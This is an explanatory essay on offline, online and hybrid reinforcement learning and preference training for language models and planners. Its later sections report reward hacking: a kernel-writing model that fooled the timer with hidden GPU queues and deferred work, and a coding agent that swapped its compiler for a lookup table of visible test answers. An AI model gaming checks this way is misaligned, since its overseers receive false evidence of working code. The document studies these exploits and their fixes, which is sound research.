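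In Shi and colleagues' analysis, when the reward is exact, DPO can at best match training directly on that reward, and it does worse if the policy network is too limited. They illustrated this with GPT-2 Large, a small language model, using another model's scores as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy network's layers to limit what it could learn, online training on the true reward beat online DPO. When they trained the whole network but used a poor reward model, online DPO did better. In another test, multiplying the true rewards by a larger factor made online DPO fall further behind. These were small experiments on avoiding harmful answers, but they show that fresh preference pairs don't always make up for the lack of an accurate reward.

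### Getting more from stored answers

Another possible explanation is that offline training does badly because of how people usually run it. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) makes two changes to DPO, GRPO and a related method. The first updates the reference policy every few steps with the trained policy's weights from one step earlier. The second limits the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each token to between about 0.22 and 4.5 before calculating the loss.

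On instruction following with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary online training achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training did. With the two changes, offline training on the same stored answers matched the online results. Offline GRPO also trained more than six times faster than online GRPO. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy, but both changes were needed to close the gap fully.

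This makes the moving reference policy in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiment more important. Their offline DPO used a fixed one, so updating it might have improved the results with the same stored answers. In their instruction-following experiment, fresh answers produced a large gain even with a fixed reference policy. Apparently, either updating the reference policy or using fresh answers can recover much of what ordinary offline training loses, at least on instruction following.

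Liu and colleagues explain their method through prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that training works better when it reflects how people perceive a model's likely answers. It isn't obvious why this should matter for a mathematics problem with one correct answer. Their only suggestion is that the reasoning is still written in human language. The method may work for more ordinary reasons, such as keeping each update small relative to a recent policy.

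How well offline training works also depends on the stored answers. Training on the quarter of the data that the starting model found least likely gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Tang and colleagues' best stored data likewise included answers from the starting model. A developer with a file of answers from other models can therefore first check how likely the starting model is to write them.

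The evidence for mathematics is more limited. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and an automatic checker, but they sampled new answers only every 64 steps, 64 times as many each time. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse with this delay, but their modified version reached 59.3% accuracy on Math500, the same as fully online training. They had to update the reference policy less often than on the instruction task, about every 12 to 24 steps, because updating it at every step made training collapse. The model still generated new answers about 25 times over the 1,600 steps, so the training was semi-online rather than offline on a fixed dataset.

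## When stored data are worth using although simulation is cheap

A small route planner can propose thousands of tours in seconds, but a large language model may need several minutes to write one long answer, which a program then checks in milliseconds. The simulator and the checker use almost no compute in either case, but a rollout also requires running the policy, which can take most of the training compute when the policy is large.

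### The cost of running the policy

Suppose a model takes 8 minutes to write a batch of answers and 2 minutes for each update on them, while checking takes no noticeable time. If a run has $U$ updates and uses each batch for $k$ of them, the total time in minutes is

$$T=U\left(\frac{8}{k}+2\right).$$

The table gives the times for 1,000 updates.

| Updates per batch | Writing answers | Updating the model | Total |
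|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 hours | 33 hours | 167 hours |
| 4 | 33 hours | 33 hours | 67 hours |
| 16 | 8 hours | 33 hours | 42 hours |
| Stored answers only | 0 hours | 33 hours | 33 hours |

Using each batch four times saves 100 hours, and generating no new answers at all saves only 33 more. In this budget, the time saved is a good reason to reuse answers but a weaker reason to stop generating new ones. The answers can also be somewhat out of date, since semi-online DPO matched online DPO with answers from a model up to 100 steps old.

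Stored answers save more time when generating answers takes up a larger share of the online run. In *Humanline*, offline GRPO was more than six times as fast as the online run. If the updates took equally long in both, generating answers would have taken up more than five sixths of the online run.

The last row of the table does not include generating the file. If the company's own model has to write the stored answers, the saving comes mainly from reusing them. For example, a team that wants to try twenty training settings can generate one file and use it for all twenty runs.

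### A research agent trained offline

Rollouts are especially expensive for research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter agent online. They ran GRPO on 64 GPUs, with eight attempts at each of 128 questions per training step. Each training step took 20 to 30 minutes, and 50 of them cost about $350 in search fees. Those 50 steps used between 1,070 and 1,600 GPU-hours, which would cost $2,100 to $3,200 at an assumed $2 per hour, several times the search fees.

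They trained their own agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline. Language models generated 66,000 questions with answers by following links between obscure subjects on the web. OffSeeker first learned to copy 33,000 successful attempts, most of them by stronger models. It then attempted each question several times, and another language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO.

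The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OffSeeker and other agents on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and on the Chinese and English versions of BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find.

| Agent and last stage of training | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, copying | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| OffSeeker-8B, offline DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
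| WebExplorer-8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| WebSailor-32B, online | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, copying | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, online | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

OffSeeker beat WebSailor-32B, an agent four times its size, on both versions of BrowseComp. It scored higher than WebExplorer, which is the same size, on GAIA but lower on BrowseComp. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong research agents don't need online training. The scores support this for agents at about the level of WebSailor-32B, but WebSailor-v2 scores far higher, and online training gave it much larger gains than DPO gave OffSeeker. The agents also differ in their data and starting models, so the scores can't show how OffSeeker would have done with online training.

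Every question in OffSeeker came with a stored answer, so a checker could have marked the final answers almost exactly, but OffSeeker used a model to rank the attempts for DPO by their logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The model can score any attempt, but its scores are estimates, like those of a learned reward model, rather than a known reward such as tour length. The experiment is therefore evidence that offline training can be worthwhile when rollouts are expensive, but it doesn't test what a learner loses by ignoring an exact reward.

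Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search fees during training as zero, which leaves out the searches needed to collect the data. Their questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls. At that rate, 33,000 attempts need about 370,000 calls, which would cost around $370 if all of them were searches at the same price. That is about as much as the 50 steps of GRPO, not counting the attempts they discarded. The advantage is that other groups can train on the released data without paying for those searches again.

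### Does online training add abilities or sharpen them?

Even with unlimited computing power, online training can't learn from successes it never finds, as with the lock that gives a reward only when it opens. Researchers disagree about how much this limits language models. If online training only makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce, new abilities must come from elsewhere, and stored solutions from people or stronger models are an obvious source.

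Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 100% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Its average accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

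In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In a separate experiment, six online algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. By contrast, training a model to copy stored solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

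One objection is that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to be lucky. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also required the reasoning to be correct, and found that the trained models did better at every $k$. But luck can't explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

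Later experiments found examples on both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after online training, but the starting model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that a model never fully solved in 128 attempts, but it solved them all after online training in stages.

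In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, in a setting where they knew everything the network had seen. They then gave it problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for its 256-token limit. Before online training, the network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. Online training that rewarded only the final symbol made these problems solvable within 16 attempts, because the network learned to combine several steps into one valid shortcut. Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, also learned such shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits.

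These shortcuts were new, but the network could earn rewards before it found them. Problems with solutions short enough to fit the limit made up 60% of its training, and the starting network could solve some of them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that online training creates new abilities through practice on solvable steps. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes all ten only 0.6% of the time. Raising each step to 95% raises the whole solution to 60%. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but a user would notice the difference.

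### A few worked examples can be enough

The results may conflict because the outcome depends on what the starting model can already do. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned each operation separately, and Qu then trained them with GRPO on problems that combined two to four operations. Before GRPO, Qu also trained some versions on 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations. The table shows the percentage of new problems the models solved in one attempt, before and after GRPO.

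| Model | No worked examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6 → 45 | 75 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 5 → 31 | 19 → 87 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 48 | 55 → 98 | 96 → 99 |

All three models carried out the separate operations almost perfectly, but without worked examples the two Qwen models learned nothing from GRPO. Gemma did learn, although it too had solved none of the test problems beforehand. Qu found in the training logs that, before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave online training a few successes to reinforce.

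Examples of whole solutions seem to matter more than practice with individual skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the basic skills from a model's online training, and the model didn't recover them. Adding the missing skills back one at a time did little for longer problems, but adding solutions that combined them restored much of the performance.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this on competition mathematics in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and they trained the first model to copy those solutions before training it with GRPO. They repeated this three times. Averaged over five models, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage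 points, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5.

The method also chose which problems to train on in each round, so the teacher's solutions may not account for all of the improvement. On Qwen3-8B, however, the method solved only 34.4% of the MATH500 problems in one attempt, compared with 46.2% for ordinary GRPO. Still, it used very few solutions, so it would take few resources to try.

This supports using stored demonstrations, but not necessarily stored preferences. Qu and Cai and colleagues trained their models to copy complete solutions. DPO only trains a model to favor a solution over a worse one, and it can lower the probability of both.

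### Mixing stored and fresh data

A learner can also keep the stored data throughout online training. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) did this in *Hybrid RL* with a form of Q-learning called Hy-Q. In each round, Hy-Q runs its current policy, adds the new steps to the stored ones, and refits its value estimates to the whole pool. In the version they analysed, the new data grow from almost nothing to half of the pool by the end.

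The stored data can contain a good sequence of actions that the learner might never find by chance. The fresh data correct overestimates of the value of untried actions, so Hy-Q needs no pessimism.

Hy-Q's guarantee requires stored data that cover at least one good policy, but these data can also include plenty of bad behaviour. The problem must also have a certain simple structure, and the model must be able to represent the targets that Q-learning computes. Under these conditions, Hy-Q needs a manageable amount of data and computing. When Song and colleagues published this result, no known method that used only stored data or only fresh data had manageable computing needs under the same assumptions.

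Hy-Q learned Montezuma's Revenge nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for exploring this game. It used 100,000 stored steps from an expert policy, in some cases mixed with random play. Conservative Q-learning, trained only on the stored steps, failed completely. Imitating the stored actions worked reasonably well until half of the steps were random, when it also failed.

This case for stored data is weaker when the simulator can return to earlier states, since a learner with resets reached a superhuman score on the same game without demonstrations. *Policy Finetuning* proves that, in the worst case, a learner with access to a good reference policy can do no better than either collecting data with that policy and learning offline, or ignoring it and learning online, whichever works better. Combining the two approaches does help when the reference policy covers only the first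 part of a task.

RLPD, the method in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), also skips offline training. It starts an ordinary off-policy learner from scratch and puts the stored data in the memory used for drawing batches. If that memory held a million stored steps and 10,000 fresh ones, a batch of 256 drawn uniformly would contain only two or three fresh steps. Several related methods balance the two sources instead. With equal shares, the same batch would contain 128 fresh steps from the start, enough to reveal what the current policy gets wrong.

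Zhou, Sekhari and colleagues (2024) also developed a hybrid version of policy gradient methods in *Offline Data Enhanced On-Policy Policy Gradient with Provable Guarantees*.

### Offline first, then online

Developers more often use the two kinds of data one after the other. Six of the eight earlier research agents that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues list were trained offline and then online. The offline stage can be copying, DPO or both, and it makes the online stage more efficient because the model succeeds more often. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If offline training raises its success rate to 10%, 57% of groups contain one, and GRPO can learn from far more of its rollouts.

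Online training raised WebSailor-v2's score on the Chinese version of BrowseComp from 28.3% after copying to 44.1%. DeepDive-9B, another research agent, scored 15.7% on the same test after copying and 15.1% after online training, so the online stage didn't help there. Neither agent used preference pairs before online training. OffSeeker did use them, and DPO added 2.4 points on this test, but it had no online stage afterwards. A developer therefore can't tell from these figures whether DPO prepares a model for online training better than copying does.

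A higher score after the offline stage can also be misleading. Qu cites a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which models that scored better after copying sometimes ended up worse after online training. The success rate over many attempts predicted the final result better. This makes sense if offline training removes alternatives that the online stage needs.

### When the simulator is wrong

Stored data from the real world can also correct a simulator. Suppose the delivery company's traffic simulator mistakenly lets vans turn left across a busy road without waiting. A planner that trains online will try many routes and learn to favour these turns, because they save time in the simulator. Its routes will then be slow in the city. More online training makes the problem worse, because the planner gets better at exploiting the simulator's errors. The company's driving logs record how long those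 turns really take.

Hou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Simulators*, combined logged data with a simulator in a method called ORIS. It trains one network to generate states like those in the logs and another to recognise such states. The simulator starts from the generated states, so the learner practises around situations that really occur. Simulated steps get less weight in training when the logs already cover the state.

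ORIS was tested on three simulated robots, with the standard simulator as the "real world" and a copy with doubled gravity as the faulty simulator. The table shows average scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. COMBO, which learns only from logs, had the best overall average of the offline methods tested.

| Source of the logs | Logs only (COMBO) | Faulty simulator only | Both (ORIS) |
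|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 21 | 28 | 34 |
| Half-trained policy | 78 | 28 | 85 |
| Everything collected while training that policy | 67 | 28 | 84 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 101 | 28 | 96 |

Online training in the faulty simulator did badly, even though the reward function was correct and rollouts were unlimited. Adding logs helped a great deal, but how much depended on the method used to combine them with the simulator. An earlier method with the same logs and simulator averaged only 34, compared with 75 for ORIS and 67 for COMBO. When the logs included expert data, learning from the logs alone worked better than combining them with the faulty simulator.

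ORIS relies on the simulator most where the logs contain no data, so it can't correct the simulator's errors in situations that nobody recorded. If the company's drivers had always avoided left turns across busy roads, their logs would contain no evidence of the simulator's mistake.

### When to train only on stored data

Purely offline training makes most sense when good data already exist and new rollouts take a lot of compute. The data should include behaviour close to the best that the developer needs, and for DPO the starting model should be likely to write at least some of the answers. OffSeeker's data fit this description fairly well. Another group that needs a similar agent can use the published data immediately, while a short online run would occupy 64 processors for most of a day.

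Training on stored data can also be the better choice when the logs record expert behaviour in the real world and the only simulator is unreliable. Gazi and colleagues point out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in settings that changed little, with either extensive access to the real environment or an accurate simulator. Systems that work with people often have neither. For these systems, they recommend alternating between learning during use and offline analysis between versions, so a fixed dataset serves only one stage of the process.

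Rare success alone doesn't justify training only offline, because a small set of demonstrations can start the learning and online training can build on it. If rollouts take a lot of compute, the developer can try reusing each batch several times before giving up on fresh data. Neither problem arises for a planner that only has to minimise tour length, so there is even less reason to train it only offline.

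## When the written reward is not what is wanted

A program can compute a tour's length exactly, but the delivery company may care about more than length. Suppose the shortest tour is 40 kilometres long and reaches a school after it has closed, while a tour of 42 kilometres gets there in time. The company would choose the longer tour, but a planner trained on length will learn to propose the shorter one because the reward leaves out opening hours.

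Reward hacking usually means that a policy scores well on the written reward by doing something its designers didn't want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it precisely in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require that the written reward and the wanted reward rise and fall together in the situations this policy meets. Hacking occurs if a policy trained on the written reward does worse on the wanted reward than the base policy.

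### How online training finds the errors

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary traffic this is a reasonable substitute, because faster traffic means shorter journeys. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars online to raise the average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the cars on the ramps didn't move. On the wanted reward, minus the total commuting time, the base policy scored about −2,300 and the trained policy about −57,000.

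Human drivers rarely park on an on-ramp, so the flaw in the reward didn't matter until training began. Online training finds such flaws the same way it finds real improvements, by making whatever scores well more likely.

Language models have exploited their tests in a similar way. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model with GRPO to write faster GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The reward was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. The timer tracked only the processor's main queue of work, so the model learned to write code that opened extra queues and moved work onto them. The timer then stopped before the work was finished. Of 250 generated programs, 82 used this trick, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. With corrected timing, the reported average speedup was about 3-fold and the median 1.4-fold.

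The model also wrote programs that secretly reduced the amount of data they had to process. GitHub users discovered that others returned an empty object that did the calculation only when the checker read the answer, after the timer had stopped.

*Kevin* (2025), another project on GPU kernels, explains why training can reinforce an exploit so strongly. If the task is too hard for the model, every legitimate attempt may fail, leaving the exploit as the only attempt with a positive reward. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts earn 0 and one exploit earns 1. GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. The exploit would get the same +3.87 if it earned only 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

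More recent models still have this problem. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of exploit, including programs that run a new kernel and ignore its result. On *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of work, automatic checks rejected 14.5% of AI agents' submissions as exploits. A hundred submissions hid work on extra queues, as the programs in *CUDA-L1* had.

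### Labels copy the reward's errors

The main argument for learning from preferences is that people can recognise a bad result without having a formula for it. A traffic engineer who watched two simulations would reject the one with blocked ramps, even if the engineer had never thought to write a rule against blocking them.

This argument fails if a program labels the pairs using the written reward. The program marks the simulation with blocked ramps as better because its average speed is higher. In the company's file, it marks the 40-kilometre tour as better than the 42-kilometre one. A policy trained with DPO on such labels learns to favour whatever scores well, including exploits.

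A better training method can't fix labels that measure the wrong thing. If one company wants short tours and another wants punctual deliveries, but both label the same pairs of tours by length, their training data will be identical.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build large programs and let them run a set of visible tests, then checked the results with hidden tests that combined the same features. One agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. It first wrote a genuine one. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked up the answers.

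| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |

The software directing the agent kept the lookup table because it passed more of the visible tests. This was a search for the best program and involved no training, but preference labels based on the visible tests would also rank the lookup table above the genuine compiler. Labels based on the hidden tests would reverse that ranking.

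### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Offline training might still limit the harm from a flawed reward. If nobody in the traffic recordings blocks an on-ramp, a pessimistic learner gives that action a low value, however much it would raise the average speed. More generally, a policy that stays close to its data has fewer chances to exploit a flaw in the reward.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found this protection to be surprisingly strong. They replaced the true rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot, the resulting policies often did much better than the policy that had collected the data. In a few cases, these policies beat ones trained on the true rewards. The researchers trained about 16,000 policies with five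 offline methods and saw the effect on many walking and object-handling tasks.

They attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that lead, even many steps later, to situations outside the dataset. Hopper's recordings end when it falls, so the learner can stay within the data for long only by staying upright. The recordings in which Hopper stayed upright longest also tended to have the highest scores.

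A pessimistic learner can learn to stay upright even when the rewards are reversed. Suppose each step upright earns −0.5, the lowest possible reward is −1, and $\gamma=0.99$. Staying upright for ever is then worth −50. The data contain nothing after a fall, so a fully pessimistic learner assigns falling the worst possible value, −100, and learns to stay upright. If the dataset instead treated a fall as the end of the attempt, with no further rewards, falling would be worth 0 and the learner would learn to fall immediately. For the two robots that can fall, Li and colleagues removed the steps where a fall ended the attempt from the data before training on wrong rewards.

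They prove a general version of the argument. A sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, while staying within the data. If every policy that does this is also good by the true reward, the learner does well even with the wrong reward.

The protection fails when the data also support bad policies. Recordings of HalfCheetah all last 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, so a policy can stay within the data and still run slowly. On most of these datasets, policies trained on wrong rewards did no better than copying the data. Wrong rewards also hurt performance on Hopper data collected by many different policies, because some of the many ways to stay within the data were poor. Conservative Q-learning was much less robust to wrong rewards than two methods with proven pessimism.

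Wide coverage helps a learner find a better policy, but it also gives the learner more room to exploit a bad reward. If the data already contain the exploit, staying close to the data preserves it. For example, a third of the 250 programs from *CUDA-L1* cheated the timer, so someone who trained offline on those programs would also be training on the cheats. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling may not easily correct a bias in the data, and that a correct reward can still lead to the wrong behaviour if the data favour that behaviour.

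Removing bad behaviour from the data can work better. On a set of safety tests, Li and colleagues deleted every step that broke a safety rule and trained ordinary offline methods on the rest. These did about as well as the best specialised methods, but the policies still broke the rules too often on tasks where the robot had to move in circles.

### When the reward hardly matters

Shin, Dragan and Brown had earlier noticed, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), that the reward barely matters in some offline tests. They trained policies with the true rewards, with every reward set to the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. The table gives some of the scores.

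| Task and source of data | True rewards | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Maze, trips to random places | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

The method in the table copies actions from the data and gives more weight to those with better results. When the rewards are all equal, it simply copies the data, which is enough if the data already contain good behaviour. In the maze, the recorded trips go to many places, so the learner needs the reward to identify the goal.

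These results are reassuring for a company worried about its reward function, because a reward that hardly affects the policy can't do much harm. But they also mean that most of the policy's quality came from whoever produced the data. A planner that has to beat the company's drivers needs to rely on the reward, so errors in it matter more. Studies that find no loss from replacing true rewards with preferences on such datasets call for the same caution, since rewards of zero might have worked equally well.

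Li and colleagues recommend testing offline methods with wrong rewards as well as the true one. This is easy when the simulator takes little compute to run. The company could train a second planner with every reward set to zero and compare it with the first on new routes.

### Over-optimisation in offline preference training

Unlike the methods that did best in Li and colleagues' tests, DPO is not explicitly pessimistic. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether offline preference training over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. SLiC is similar to the other two but stops pushing the preferred and rejected summaries apart once the gap reaches a set margin. They varied the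 strength of the penalty and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates first rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the largest models usually did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{win rate}\approx d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

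The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found this kind of curve for online training against a learned reward model, using a separate, fixed model in place of human judges. Tang and colleagues' experiments on summaries and chat also showed a rise and fall in both online and offline training.

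The problem was less severe for IPO and for larger models. With IPO, the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) showed little or no decline. For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the quality of the summaries, so a developer can't use them to decide when to stop training. A company that can score new attempts could compare saved versions of its planner instead, but it would still be choosing by the written reward.

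Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss, which lets probability move to answers outside the data, as Song and colleagues also described. They demonstrated this by training a small network that made a sequence of three-way choices on a single preference pair. With all three methods, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

Here, probability moves to answers that nobody has scored, whereas a policy that blocks an on-ramp has found behavior that does score well under the written reward. A planner trained by DPO on flawed labels can have both problems.

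### Reweighting the stored pairs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to fix the second problem without collecting new answers. DPO's implicit KL penalty covers only answers from the old policy, so it stops working properly as the new policy moves away. They multiply the loss for each pair by

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;c\right).$$

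This is importance sampling, which reweights old samples so that their average matches that of new samples. The cap $c$ stops a few pairs from dominating. At the start, $w=1$ if $c \ge 1$. If training makes the winner half as likely and the loser a tenth as likely, $w$ falls to 0.05 and the pair has little further influence. As more stored answers become unlikely, training gradually stops by itself.

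They tested this on summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With a weak penalty, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version kept improving or held steady. In a separate test on conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, the weighted version's answers beat the dataset's chosen ones 74% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO.

In the summary experiment, DPO over-optimised even though the reward model that labelled the pairs also judged the results. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the reward is wrong. If the labels favour blocked ramps, the weighted loss favours them too. Weighting also cannot add information about answers that are missing from the file.

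### Limiting what an online policy can exploit

Online training can compute a penalty from the current policy's behavior. This is usually a KL penalty on the policy's actions, which prevents an exploit only if the penalty is larger than the reward gained from the exploit. The training objective in *CUDA-L1* includes a KL penalty, but the model still learned to exploit the reward.

In long tasks, small changes in the actions can also add up. Suppose that at each step the base policy has a 0.1% chance of entering a state it can't leave, and the new policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence at each step is only about 0.014, but after 100 steps the base policy has entered the state 10% of the time and the new policy 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the written reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave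 only slightly less insulin than the base policy left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

They therefore penalise changes in the states the policy visits as well as in its actions. With $d^\pi(s,a)$ again for the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, the objective is

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right].$$

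The penalty is large if the policy spends much of its time where the base policy rarely goes, and infinite if it goes where the base policy never does. Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning uses a penalty of the same form, but applies it to the choice of action in each state.

The right $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the written reward, where $r$ is the correlation between the written and wanted rewards under the base policy. A higher correlation therefore calls for a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in the wanted reward. For example, if $r=0.9$, $\chi^2=4$, and the written reward has risen by 1.5 standard deviations, the wanted reward must have risen by at least 0.7 of its own standard deviations. They show that almost none of the penalties based only on actions can give such a guarantee.

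To apply the penalty, they train a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and reduce the reward for those that look unusual for the base policy. This requires fresh rollouts, which a simulator can supply with little compute. The table shows scores on the wanted reward, in thousands for traffic and insulin. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the written reward leaves out their political downsides.

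| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Written reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Written reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Written reward, penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Wanted reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters, but only the second clearly improved on the base policy in all three tasks. These scores use the penalty strength that worked best on the wanted reward, which a designer normally can't measure. Staying close to the base policy also limited performance in the pandemic task, where training on the wanted reward did far better. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes a single answer, but they differ when a model works through many steps with tools.

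If the designers know what is wrong with the reward, correcting it is better than any penalty, because the policy is then free to improve. *CUDA-L1* made the timer wait for every queue and required the output to be a real, finished result. It also limited how much any one score could influence training, and used another model to inspect the code whenever the reward jumped. In *Kevin*, the model optimised the easy parts of a program and left the hard part to a standard library, so any answer that used the library's functions received zero reward.

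Corrections like these deal only with the exploits that someone has noticed. Adding more tests doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Which comparisons add information

Human comparisons can reveal an error in the written reward that nobody knew to correct. Shin and colleagues used comparisons labeled by people and by a program. In their standard tests, the program labeled whichever recorded clip had earned more true reward as the better one, so its labels added no information to that reward. They fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a policy offline on its scores. On two mazes, their best version improved on a random policy by 86% and 93% as much as training with the true rewards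 did.

In another test, people compared clips of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze. They used these comparisons to teach it to circle the maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a complete circle and no written reward described one. All six participants in a study managed this.

People can therefore add information using stored clips, but they can only object to behaviour the clips contain. If no recorded driver blocks an on-ramp, nobody can mark blocking one as bad. The behaviour appears once a policy starts training on average speed, so people need to see fresh rollouts, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. They also need to keep judging new rollouts, because a reward model fitted to their earlier choices has errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

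People can also miss such problems. Someone comparing two GPU programs by their reported running times would have been misled too, and would have had to read the code to notice the hidden queues.

The delivery company can keep using a program to measure length and have dispatchers compare only a sample of the planner's latest tours, especially any that look unlike what the drivers used to do. The dispatchers' choices give the company new information only when they reflect something the length function leaves out, as when a dispatcher picks the 42-kilometre tour because the school closes early.
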